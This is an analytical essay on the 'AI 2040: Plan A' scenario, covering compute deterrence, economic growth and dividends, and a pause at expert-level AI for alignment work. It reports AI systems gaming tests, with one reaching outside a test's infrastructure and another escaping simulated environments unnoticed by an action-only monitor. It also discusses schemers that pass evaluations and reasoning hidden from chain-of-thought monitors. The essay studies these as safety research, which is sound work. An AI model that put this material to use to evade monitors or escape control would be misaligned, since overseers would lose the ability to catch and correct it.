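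Kokotajlo accepts that a bluff could succeed. In his example of the new president, other countries think the American safety case is probably right, so they don't dare destroy the data centres and hope for the best. He considers this much better than the present course, since the world would have had years to study AI and criticise the safety case. He says other countries would act if they were really frightened. But their fear might not match the real danger, and he admits that they might have been fooled. His comparison with the present course also counts the extra time gained from the slowdown but leaves out the faster intelligence explosion at the end.

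Nuclear-style deterrence is less reassuring in Plan A than it sounds, because fear of retaliation would protect the country that broke the deal. During the Cold War, the United States didn't launch nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union because the Soviets would have launched theirs in return, and the same fear held back the Soviets. By the same logic, if the United States broke the deal, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's.

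A closer comparison is the American promise to use nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That promise also threatened a mutual disaster in response to something less than a nuclear attack. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. Still, the Soviet Union never invaded, perhaps because even a modest chance that the Americans meant it was enough. Mutually assured compute destruction could work in the same way, because a country breaking the deal would need to be confident enough that its rival would back down to gamble most of its economy on it.

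Friedman raises the opposite worry, that a government might act too readily. Unlike nuclear submarines, data centres within an enemy's reach can't survive a surprise attack, which could tempt their owner to strike early or in response to a false alarm. But a first strike wouldn't stop the other side from retaliating, because its missiles and kill-switch codes aren't in its data centres. The greater temptation would be to use the compute before losing it, since a government that expected an attack within a week and thought it could reach superintelligence in a day would have a strong reason to try.

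Davidson's possible fix is for governments, as the stock of compute grows, to give "highly reliable AI systems" the power to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. The proposal would also give AIs final authority over something important years before 2040, the date until which Plan A puts this off.

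A better approach would be to make destruction less harmful. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that the reserves could include huge numbers of chips with a particular, relatively safe AI built permanently into the hardware. These chips could keep hospitals and factories running after a breakdown, but nobody could use them to train a successor. If most of the economy ran on them, a government could destroy all the other chips without ruining its citizens. This would weaken the incentive to stay in the deal, but the tradeoff is probably good, because a smaller punishment that governments would impose is more useful than an enormous one that they wouldn't.

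### What China would gain

Davidson's other big worry is that Plan A strengthens China. Today China is well behind in compute and in its ability to invent new methods. Under the deal its share of compute grows, and it can read everyone's research. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now.

If both sides did destroy the computers, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute. But it would keep the published methods and probably much of the latest chip technology, and it has more industry to rebuild with than the United States. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory could well lead to a single global dictator. He still doesn't consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because he thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

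Kokotajlo replies that the deal gives up the United States' lead in methods but secures its lead in compute. He calls the shared research "a serious concession to China" and part of the reason China might sign. Americans who find the terms too generous could bargain for something in return. Friedman doubts that any bargain would satisfy both sides, because Washington could reject the deal over the same access that attracts Beijing, and Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

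The reserves create a further imbalance because mutual destruction of data centres would increase America's compute advantage over China from less than two to one to ten to one. An American threat to destroy Chinese data centres is therefore more believable than a Chinese threat to destroy American ones. An American president who saw China catching up might even welcome a breakdown. Negotiators could reduce this problem by dividing the reserves more equally, but then the United States would give up its compute lead after all.

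### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson leans towards reversing the plan's approach. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal broke down, anyone racing to build more advanced AI would have only the chips they started with, and building more would take time. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it. Larsen would like someone to write a scenario that limits compute instead of methods, and notes that a compute limit would be easier to enforce.

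Plan A still has good reasons for preferring hardware. Nobody can take back a published method, and Kokotajlo suspects that much of the danger comes from changes in how AIs work rather than from their size. Running more and larger AIs of a familiar kind would be only slightly riskier, while a new design could break the techniques developers use for alignment and control.

More compute also lets developers choose safer designs that are less efficient. Plan A calls this loss of efficiency a safety tax. For example, an AI that reasons in readable text might need ten times as much compute as one that reasons in neuralese, streams of numbers that people can't read. Developers can make up for that within a year or two if compute is growing quickly, but if it is frozen, everything they do is ten times slower.

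Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage, but replies that people will have to learn to align neuralese AIs eventually. To limit the damage from leaks, developers could favour methods that covert projects would struggle to copy. A reader of the Forethought essay was unconvinced, and asked what would happen if somebody found a design that learned from very little data and kept learning on the job. Regulators can count chips, but they would have to judge each software idea, and software progress is hard to predict.

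Davidson's best argument is that starting with software keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether governments can destroy data centres fast enough or eliminate covert projects. If the software route goes badly, they can still begin building data centres, though this would take a while. But if they start with hardware and then find that they can't reliably destroy it, they have to persuade everyone to scrap the most valuable machines in the world.

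The argument for starting with software is right that chips can't be taken back, but software advances can't be either. A much more efficient method could save a covert project years of work, and returning to hardware later wouldn't make anyone forget the method.

Governments could also choose a limit between a freeze and a 10,000-fold increase. The same Forethought reader also asked whether it would make sense to slow the production of compute as well. Suppose the deal capped growth in the world's compute at tenfold. That would be enough to cover Kokotajlo's tenfold safety tax. With Davidson's multiplier, a year-long explosion would shrink to 73 days, long enough for leaders to confirm a breach and argue about what to do. They would also have far less compute to destroy. But the world would give up much of the economic growth expected under Plan A, since that growth depends on running enormous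 numbers of AIs and robots.

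## Limiting economic growth and sharing its proceeds

The capability limit restricts how capable each AI may be, but not how many AIs companies run. According to 80,000 Hours, by the mid-2030s the scenario's AIs are like people but cheaper and faster, and their population doubles once or twice a year. Adding workers at that rate makes the economy grow very quickly, even if no individual AI improves.

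Ordinary economies can't do this because it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, and extra machines help only up to a point, since somebody has to operate them. Once AIs and robots can operate the machines, capital can "self-replicate", as Trammell and Korinek put it in a review of economists' models, with machines building more machines. Restrepo (2025) concludes that if computers can do all economically valuable work, output in the long run rises in proportion to compute and human labour. Because only compute keeps growing, the economy then ends up growing about as fast as compute does.

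### A small model of the boom

Suppose an economy has 100 human workers and 5 AIs, and each AI does as much work as one person. The number of people stays the same, the number of AIs doubles every year, and output equals the total number of workers, humans and AIs combined.

| Year | People | AIs | Output | Growth since the year before | Share of work done by AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 105 | – | 5% |
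| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 17% | 29% |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 29% | 44% |
| 5 | 100 | 160 | 260 | 44% | 62% |
| 6 | 100 | 320 | 420 | 62% | 76% |
| 7 | 100 | 640 | 740 | 76% | 86% |
| 8 | 100 | 1,280 | 1,380 | 86% | 93% |

In this model, the number of AIs doubles every year, but they hardly affect total output until there are nearly as many of them as people. Each year's growth equals the share of work that AIs did the year before, so it approaches 100% as AIs come to do nearly all the work.

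The boom is faster in the scenario than in the model. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. The model takes roughly five years to get from 20% to 85%. For that to happen in three years, the AI workforce would have to grow 2.8-fold a year, and the economy would grow by about 75% a year on average.

80,000 Hours puts growth in AI 2040: Plan A at about 85% by 2032–33, while Hamamoto puts it at about 50% for 2032. The usual American rate is about 3%. The two figures may describe different points in the same acceleration, or come from different versions of the text, which the authors were still correcting in September.

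### Why governments would limit growth

Later in the scenario, the countries agree that no economy may more than double in a year, to stop one country from outgrowing the others. The limit still allows rapid growth, consistent with Kokotajlo's remark to Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. Each year the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large and the Chinese one 2 times as large, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25. If the two economies started equal, after ten years America's would be about nine times (1.25¹⁰) the size of China's, and America could easily overpower China. Differences in growth matter much less at today's rates, where a country that grows at 3% for ten years gains only about 10% on one that grows at 2%.

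A country that saw itself falling behind this quickly would be tempted to cheat or attack while it still could. A shared limit removes the fear of falling behind, as long as each side can check that the other is keeping to it.

The countries enforce the limit through cap and trade, which governments already use for pollution. They fix the total number of permits for compute and robots, and companies need permits to run either. Companies can buy permits from others that value them less. The countries divide robots in the same proportions as compute, so 45% go to countries other than the United States and China. Hamamoto notes that most of that share goes to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, which leaves little for most of Africa and Latin America.

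A permit system controls machines, which inspectors can count, and affects growth only indirectly. If better software let one chip do the work of two, output could rise without any new permits. Regulators would then have to issue fewer permits to hold growth to one doubling, and companies that had just improved their software would object.

The countries also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This makes robots and factories easier to count, but Alexander gives safety as the main reason. Somebody could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon, and inspectors are more likely to notice this when such research is allowed only in certain areas. The zones also keep gigantic factories away from people's homes.

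### The citizens' dividend

Permits can raise a lot of money because they are scarce. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year to own and run and does work worth $100,000. If companies want more robots than there are permits, they will bid up to $80,000 for a permit. If permits are plentiful, the price falls towards zero. A government that relaxed the limit would get more growth but might collect less revenue.

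The American government pays most of this revenue to its citizens as a dividend. According to the launch text quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. Alexander's figures, probably from an earlier draft, are $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

Alexander's version of the dividend rises 64-fold in two years. He explains that the prices of most goods collapse, so the government pegs the dividend to compute instead, and it grows with chip production. The dollar amounts are also adjusted for deflation. If prices fell by 90%, for example, a $100,000 payment would buy what $1 million buys today, so it would appear in the scenario as $1 million.

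These two effects could produce a very large increase, but Alexander doesn't show how they produce this particular one. Even if compute kept growing fivefold a year, as in the early 2030s, it would rise only 25-fold in the two years to 2035. Each unit of compute would have to buy 2.6 times as many goods to make up the difference. That is possible if robots lower the price of goods faster than chip prices fall, but it is a separate assumption.

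The dividend's cost is another reason to prefer the published figures. If the American economy is worth $40 trillion in 2031, grows by 50% in 2032 and 85% in 2033, and then doubles twice, the dividend for about 270 million adults would cost the following.

| Year and version | Size of the economy | Dividend per adult | Total cost | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032, published text | $60 trillion | $45,000 | $12 trillion | 20% |
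| 2035, published text | $444 trillion | $1 million | $270 trillion | 61% |
| 2035, Alexander | $444 trillion | $1.6 million | $432 trillion | 97% |

Alexander's dividend would take almost everything the country produced and leave hardly anything for building new robots and chips. The published dividend is conceivable if machines do 85% of the work and the government uses permits to collect most of what they earn. But 61% of the country's output is still a very large share for a government to collect, more than twice what the US federal government spends today.

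In some respects, people would also feel less rich than the dollar figures suggest. According to a footnote that Hamamoto reports, goods and mental work become very cheap, while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive. An American with $1 million a year could have a new robot-built flat in a new city, but perhaps not one in Manhattan, since everyone else would have that income too.

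Adults outside the United States and China would get much less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. China is left out because it has its own boom. An American would receive about 37 times as much as a foreigner in 2032 and about 110 times as much in 2035. *Plan A* calls this "a concession to political reality" and doesn't claim that it is fair. The gap could become a problem for the deal, though, because countries that gain little from the deal have little reason to help enforce it.

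### Life with few jobs

According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37 in the scenario, compared with roughly 60% of adults today. Hamamoto found a slower decline in the October version, from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the value of the compute that could do the same work, so if a computer can do an accountant's job for $2,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant much more. The permits limit the fall in wages by making AI labour expensive. In the robot example, a person could still earn up to $100,000 for the same work, because that is what the robot costs once its owner has paid for the permit. Some of the fall in employment must be voluntary, since few people with a dividend of $1 million would take a job that paid $50,000.

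Kokotajlo expects people to be materially very comfortable and is less sure about everything else. He told 80,000 Hours that political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" and that many ideologies would wither. Social change would be very fast by historical standards, but slower than you would expect from the number of AIs, because people would still think at their usual speed.

He also worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The dividend replaces people's wages but not the power they had when they could strike and the state needed their taxes. A government that gets most of its revenue from permits could cut the dividend without losing revenue. Plan A relies on voters, courts and the wide spread of AI to prevent that.

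### Could an economy grow this fast?

A week after the launch, Pethokoukis (2026), an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, attacked these numbers in *Superintelligence soon*. He proposed that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise plainly is. By Hamamoto's account, Pethokoukis doubts that there is any realistic scenario with 50% growth in a year "that isn't really science fantasy". He thinks 50% over five years, or about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. He also doubts that people would accept an employment rate of 12%.

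Absurd economics would not make the whole plan absurd. Inspectors could count chips just as well if the economy grew by 3%. But the dividend, the permits and much of the deal's appeal depend on the boom, so it matters whether Pethokoukis is right about growth.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that covers all of Plan A's boom. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast is harder to dismiss because they agree with much of what AI developers expect. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in capabilities has already begun.

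AI could improve a lot while the economy grows little, partly because of how statisticians measure growth. They weight each industry by how much people spend on its products. If AI made some goods so cheap that they took up only 5% of spending, doubling their output would add only about 5 percentage points to growth. Most of the economy would then consist of goods and services that AI couldn't make cheap.

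The same problem appears if people remain essential to production. If people had to do 10% of the work that goes into everything, the economy could grow only tenfold before it ran out of workers, even if all of them moved into that 10%. In the calculation above, it is already 11 times larger in 2035 than in 2031. With 8% of Americans working instead of 60%, the work that only people can do would have to shrink to about 1% of the total.

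The scenario itself contains a sign of such bottlenecks. Benzinga quotes a passage set around 2033 in which 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed. Counting nights and weekends, they work as many hours as about 5 billion full-time employees, more than the world's entire workforce. Yet AIs and robots did only about 20% of the work by value in 2032. An extra hour of AI labour must therefore be worth much less than an hour of human labour then, whereas the small model treats the two as equal.

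Restrepo separates work that is essential for growth from work that isn't. The economy eventually automates all the essential work, and people may keep some of the rest, possibly including live theatre, without slowing growth. If that is right, the disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do the last few per cent of essential work. Plan A requires them to be able to do it by about 2035, but Restrepo's result is about the long run.

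#### Robots and chips

Much of the remaining work is physical, so the date depends on robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make 262 million in 2032, nearly three times the number of motor vehicles the world makes today. If production doubled once a year, they would make 2 million. Epoch AI warns that the fast trend starts from a tiny base. Production of robotic arms, a more mature industry, doubles only every eight years.

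*The industrial explosion* argues that AIs could get around the early shortage by first directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and a fully automated system of factories could copy itself about once a year with present technology. This supports the scenario's growth rates, but a limit of one doubling a year would then hardly restrain the robots. Robot permits would be cheap, and most of the dividend would have to come from compute.

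Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the scenario needs. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the scenario's rate for the early 2030s.

#### Customers and slow adopters

If 92% of Americans have no job, the dividend lets them keep buying goods. The rest of the demand comes from investment, because an economy that doubles every year spends a large part of its output on new factories, power stations and chips. The dividend is therefore necessary for the boom as well as for fairness, at least in industries that sell to ordinary people.

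Slow adoption seems the more serious objection. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and regulators, unions and professional bodies can delay them further. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, against the growth that an expanding AI workforce could bring. Plan A's economic zones partly address the objection because companies can build automated factories there from scratch instead of converting old ones, but hospitals, schools and courts would still have to reorganise in place.

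Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* tested several of these obstacles in a simulation of the economy, including labour market frictions and investor uncertainty. The obstacles slowed the acceleration less than the researchers had expected. Epoch AI concludes that it is unjustified either to be certain that explosive growth will happen or to be confident that it is impossible. Even the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth.

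The scenario's main response to critics is a supplement, *Economics of Plan A*, to which Alexander directs anyone who finds triple-digit growth crazy. According to Hamamoto, the team behind the scenario is unsure of the exact numbers, which come from its own economic model, and is confident only that AI will transform the economy and let governments build up something like enormous sovereign wealth funds. That claim is much weaker and much easier to defend than 85% growth in 2033.

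### If growth is far lower

If Moll and Imas are right and the American economy grows by 5% a year from 2031, it would be worth about $49 trillion in 2035 instead of $444 trillion. If permits raised 5% of that $49 trillion, each adult would get about $9,000 a year, which would supplement a salary but not adequately replace one.

Most people would probably still have jobs in that world, so they would need the dividend less. The dangerous case is in between, where AIs take over much office work but a shortage of robots holds back growth in the rest of the economy. Millions of people would lose their incomes before there was enough new wealth to replace those incomes, and voters might blame the deal.

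Slower growth would make parts of the deal easier. If one country grew at 5% and another at 4%, they would not need to limit growth to keep the balance of power. Companies would probably build fewer data centres, so less compute would be available for a race if the deal collapsed, and governments would lose less by destroying that compute. But safety research would also have less compute, and hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's total.

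If growth were only 5% a year, the deal would also have less to offer. Alexander argues to people who dislike slowing down that Plan A's slow world would grow faster than their fast one. That argument would fail at 5%, and leaders would have to sign mostly out of fear of AI. Leaders might still have just as much to fear, because AIs could automate AI research long before they could run farms, hospitals and building sites, so low growth would not be evidence that a deal is unnecessary.

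A government that doesn't know which of these worlds is coming shouldn't promise its citizens a fixed sum. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares 24 policies for labour, welfare and taxation, recommends a phased approach built around a negative income tax. The state would pay people whose income is below a certain level, and pay them less as they earn more. This would be affordable while most people still worked, and would become similar to Plan A's dividend if nearly everyone stopped working.

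## The pause at top-expert level and the safety work done in it

In 2035 the scenario's best AIs match or surpass top human experts in every profession, and governments stop raising the capability limit. Without a deal, companies would have reached this level in 2030 and superintelligence two months later, according to a supplement quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040: Plan A*. The pause extends those two months to about five years, which people and AIs spend on alignment.

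### Why the limit stops there

Plan A argues that the pause should come at top-expert level because such AIs can do alignment research and people can still contain them. If governments stopped earlier, the AIs would be less useful for this research, and researchers would be studying systems less like a superintelligence. If they stopped later, people could no longer judge what the AIs did. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that at roughly human level, a human expert can still look at a task and say what the correct behaviour would have been.

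The *Alignment Roadmap*, a supplement by Greenblatt and Larsen, gives more exact milestones. They call it a "very rough draft" and wrote it for Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of only 1 to 12 months. Its definitions are still useful for Plan A, but its schedule isn't. The table follows a reader's summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*. "Scheming" means pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate.

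| Milestone | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial transformative AI | AIs speed up the labour in AI research at least threefold, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | AIs become very useful for safety work, and scheming becomes a serious concern |
| Minimum handoff-level AI | AIs are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can trust them | The developer pauses |
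| Handoff | AIs at that level are also trustworthy | AIs manage the development of their successors |
| Maximum controllable AI | The most capable AIs that control can contain at a reasonable cost | Going further requires trust in the AIs themselves |

(The roadmap's handoff is about managing research, so it differs from the scenario's handover of government powers in 2040.)

A pause at the second milestone makes sense only if control still works there. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it will, but they aren't sure. In Plan C they would accept some risk of losing control to get that far, because rivals are close behind. Under Plan A, governments could stop earlier and work for longer with weaker AIs.

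A single limit also doesn't reflect how uneven AI abilities are. AIs tend to be worse at work that is hard to check, which includes much of alignment research. By the time an AI is as good as the best alignment researchers, it might be far better than any human hacker. Governments would then have to choose between pausing with AIs that are poor at the needed alignment research and allowing AIs that are harder to contain. They could make this tradeoff less severe by training AIs specifically for safety research, but that training might also make them better at other things.

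The number of AIs keeps growing during the pause. At the rates given for the later 2030s, the world's compute grows 3- to 32-fold from 2035 to 2040. With more AIs running, rare failures happen more often. If an AI does something seriously wrong once in a billion tasks, a billion AIs doing 100 tasks a day would produce about 100 such incidents daily, and ten times as many AIs would produce about 1,000. Monitoring therefore has to keep growing even while the AIs stay the same.

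### AIs that watch other AIs

The safety programme starts with control, which doesn't require anyone to trust the AIs. Several AIs from other companies monitor each AI at work. Other teams of people and AIs keep testing the safeguards, and engineers fix the weaknesses those teams find. Astral Codex Ten adds that the monitoring AIs also come from other countries, and that guards search people entering and leaving the data centres.

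Using different developers' AIs to monitor for serious incidents helps if the AIs have different faults. If each of three monitors misses 10% of incidents and their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1%. If they share a blind spot, three monitors are no better than one at catching the incidents it hides. Plan A may make shared blind spots more likely, because developers publish their methods and can copy one another. Governments might want to pay some developers to keep using different methods and data, even if this made their AIs less competitive.

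The best evidence for control is that skilled teams try hard to defeat the safeguards and repeatedly fail. These tests mostly measure an AI's abilities, which are easier to establish than its goals. But Kokotajlo acknowledges that they build confidence only about failures somebody has thought of.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an unexpected failure during a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The AI ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure. This set off a security alert and caused no damage, but AISI warns that its count of cheating attempts in tests is a lower bound, since its monitor may miss some.

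Alexander would also prepare to bargain with an AI that escaped or nearly escaped, instead of treating it as an outright enemy. An AI that expects a tolerable deal has less reason to do something desperate. But it might also have more reason to try escaping, so the offer would have to be worth less than what the AI could get by cooperating from the start.

### Making expert-level AIs honest

Kokotajlo expects control to reveal that the AIs are misaligned. They would have unintended vices, such as occasional dishonesty, but wouldn't be perfectly evil. Researchers would then change the training and see how the AIs changed.

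Some of the improvements are fairly mundane. Companies probably train their AIs on some programming exercises where the only way to earn a reward is to cheat. They try to find and repair these exercises, but it isn't their highest priority during a race. With more time, they could clean up the data thoroughly. They could also improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, and redesign AIs to make them easier to understand.

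Kokotajlo hopes that a couple of years and a huge investment will produce AIs that are "non-robustly virtuous". Such an AI would understand honesty much as people do and have a strong aversion to lying. Researchers could trace where in training it learned the concept and how the concept came to guide its actions. It might still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested, or make a mistake when designing its successor.

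To trust AIs this far, people would need good results on tests unlike those used in training, and interpretability results that showed no hidden plans. The tests alone aren't enough because a scheming AI would try to pass them. The roadmap therefore relies heavily on creating AIs that resemble schemers, then checking whether researchers' methods can detect and correct them. Some of these AIs would develop hidden aims during training, while others would be trained to act as if they had them. A looser analogue is an AI that expresses conservative political views only when confident that the user is conservative.

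These AIs may all be poor guides to how a real schemer would behave. The roadmap distinguishes methods that visibly fail from methods that fail while seeming to work. After a visible failure, researchers have lost time but can try something else. If they miss the failure, they may give a dangerous AI more authority, leaving only control measures to stop it.

Correcting an AI can also hide the problem. If researchers catch it cheating and train it to stop, it may become honest or just harder to catch, and they can't use the same test to find out which. The roadmap recommends reconsidering where the AI is used, telling the public, and keeping records good enough to convince rival companies and countries that the incident was real. Plan A's public training logs would help with the last two.

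The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, expects the plan to fail before this stage is complete. According to Kokotajlo, its researchers think decision-makers will approve AIs that only appear to be aligned. Plan A also identifies a harmful design that passes every safeguard as its greatest concern. The objection is strong because every later stage relies on these AIs working honestly. Better tests would help, but interpretability probably has to improve a great deal before anyone could rule out an AI that is skilled at deception.

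### Research by AIs that nobody fully trusts

Once the AIs seem honest, Plan A puts enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. This is circular, since people use AIs they don't fully trust to find out how to make AIs trustworthy. Alexander calls it "a sort of bootstraps problem".

Relying on AIs to help make AIs trustworthy is less circular if trust grows in small steps. An AI doesn't have to be trustworthy to find a bug that a person can then confirm, or to attack a safeguard and show that the attack worked. Researchers can use these results to improve both control and training, then give the next AIs work that is somewhat harder to check. Each step needs evidence that doesn't depend on the claims of the AI being given more trust.

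For harder work, the roadmap suggests giving AIs problems whose answers people know but the AIs don't. An AI might try to rediscover an unpublished result in alignment theory, or design a rocket without test flights, which engineers would then build and fly. Success would show that the AI can reason well without constant feedback, but not that it will be equally careful when no one can check the answer. An AI that wanted more authority would also do its best on these tests.

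Even honest AIs could produce bad research. They might write what reviewers like to read, and current AIs are good at philosophy that sounds valid but isn't. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of the scenario's authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent "may be very difficult and not happen by default". The author wished the group had thought about this more carefully, and said Plan A relies on many people having years of access to roughly human-level AIs.

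Human checking quickly becomes a bottleneck. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, which amounts to 100 billion researcher-years every year. If a million people did nothing but review that work, each would have one hour for every 50 years of research. People would have to rely on AIs to check nearly all of it and to choose which parts humans see.

The roadmap similarly argues, as a reason not to scale further, that smarter AIs might not speed up research if they had to wait for people to understand the results. So having many AIs helps most with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Mathematical proofs are the best case, since a simple program can check them.

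#### Designs that people could prove safe

In the last stage, researchers look for AIs whose good behaviour doesn't have to be inferred from tests. In Alexander's best case, more mathematical AIs replace today's, and researchers prove that the new ones are aligned or at least accept correction. Kokotajlo thinks the result might be a hybrid of a neural network and something else. If full proof were impossible, each trusted generation of AIs could design a slightly better one, creating a chain of trust.

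A proof would remove much of the circularity, because people could check it without trusting the AI that wrote it. But it would only show that an AI satisfies a formal definition. If the definition of honesty allowed misleading people with true statements, an AI could be proven honest and still mislead them. Deciding whether a definition captures what people mean is the kind of philosophical work that AIs may be worst at.

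Kokotajlo admits that there may be no robust solution. In that case the pause can continue, and the roadmap also mentions an alternative, whole brain emulation, or running a copy of a human mind on a computer. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years with powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars. That would fit into Plan A's pause, but it would create another technology for governments to control.

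*A short summary of AI 2040: Plan A* raises the concern that safety research may not get enough money. Companies earn less from discovering methods they have to publish, including safety methods. Governments could pay for the research out of permit revenue or require companies to devote a share of their compute to it. Leaving this research to the market would be unwise, since the plan succeeds only if alignment does.

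### Why months are too short

Some people in AI companies expect to fix alignment problems as they appear, perhaps with a delay of a few months. Besides the danger of hidden failures, Kokotajlo objects that these delays add up. AI designs may change fundamentally several times before superintelligence, with many training runs and adjustments for each change. If developers had to stop four times, for six months each, they would lose two years.

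The safety tax also includes extra time. Kokotajlo compares the tax to the price of seat belts and airbags in a car, and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers, because nobody has ever had to make a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values. He finds it plausible that a billion fast, honest AI researchers would finish the work in "a few years". The scenario's heading for the pause, which appears in a link in Larsen's post, is "Five centuries in five years". This fits AIs that think 100 times as fast as people.

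The roadmap's figures suggest a much smaller gain. In one estimate, AIs that speed up the labour in AI research by some factor speed up safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6, because safety work is harder to check. A threefold speed-up in AI research then makes safety research 1.9 times faster, and a fifteenfold speed-up makes it five times faster. The roadmap's average speed-up for safety research across this range is about threefold.

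Larsen's 80% interval for the speed-up in AI research when the developer pauses is 5x to 100x. Applying the same rule gives 2.6x to 16x for safety research, so a five-year pause would produce the equivalent of 13 to 79 years of human work. The lower figure is barely more than the decade that Kokotajlo considers too short. The calculation is rough, and Plan A would provide more chips and more time to improve the AIs' research skills than Plan C. But Greenblatt expects safety research to fall even further behind as capabilities increase, so it would be unwise to count on five centuries of progress.

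### Whether AIs' written reasoning stays readable

Many current AIs write out their reasoning before they act. Kokotajlo compares them to a person who forgets their thoughts and has to rely on notes. An AI would have to work out any long, complicated plot in these notes, where a monitor could read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring this reasoning but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

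Plan A assumes that AIs' reasoning will stay readable, since companies that aren't racing have no reason to rush towards neuralese. Recent evidence makes this assumption look less safe. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that make AIs possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

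Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers didn't measure how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Another experiment shows what monitors might miss if they could no longer read AIs' reasoning. Researchers told models to break out of simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results don't show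 that AIs would try to escape on their own, but a plan that depends on control has to account for AIs that would.

The cause of the change matters for Plan A. One possible cause is that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they become more capable in general. If so, monitoring could get worse even if companies don't choose unreadable reasoning, because Plan A lets them train better models until 2035, mostly by using more compute.

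If unwritten reasoning improved by the same factor twice more, AIs could solve, without showing any working, problems that take a student about 30 hours. Two measurements are too few for a forecast, but the scenario allows many years for such improvements. That is far less reasoning than a secret plan lasting years would require, but it might be enough for an AI to work out how to weaken a piece of safety research without leaving a trace in its notes.

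Plan A's slower pace would still help. Before each rise in the capability limit, governments could measure how much reasoning AIs do without writing it down, and refuse designs that hide too much. Developers could also redesign training so that AIs rely more on what they write, as Kokotajlo suggests. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Readable reasoning should therefore be a condition for raising the limit, and governments may have to pause below top-expert level if developers can't meet it.

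### AI for forecasting and public debate

The scenario's AIs also help people make decisions. *AI for Epistemics*, another supplement, covers AI forecasters and advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to compare policies. According to Alexander, these advisers are the scenario's explanation for why governments become willing to act sensibly. Because the advisers are trustworthy, they convince people that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives could be disastrous.

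Some of this work could begin now. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. It also proposes that AIs write many forecasting questions and later determine the answers, which would produce data for training better forecasters. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* recommends that many AIs work together on a shared, carefully checked body of public knowledge, and reports "signs of life" in an early experiment.

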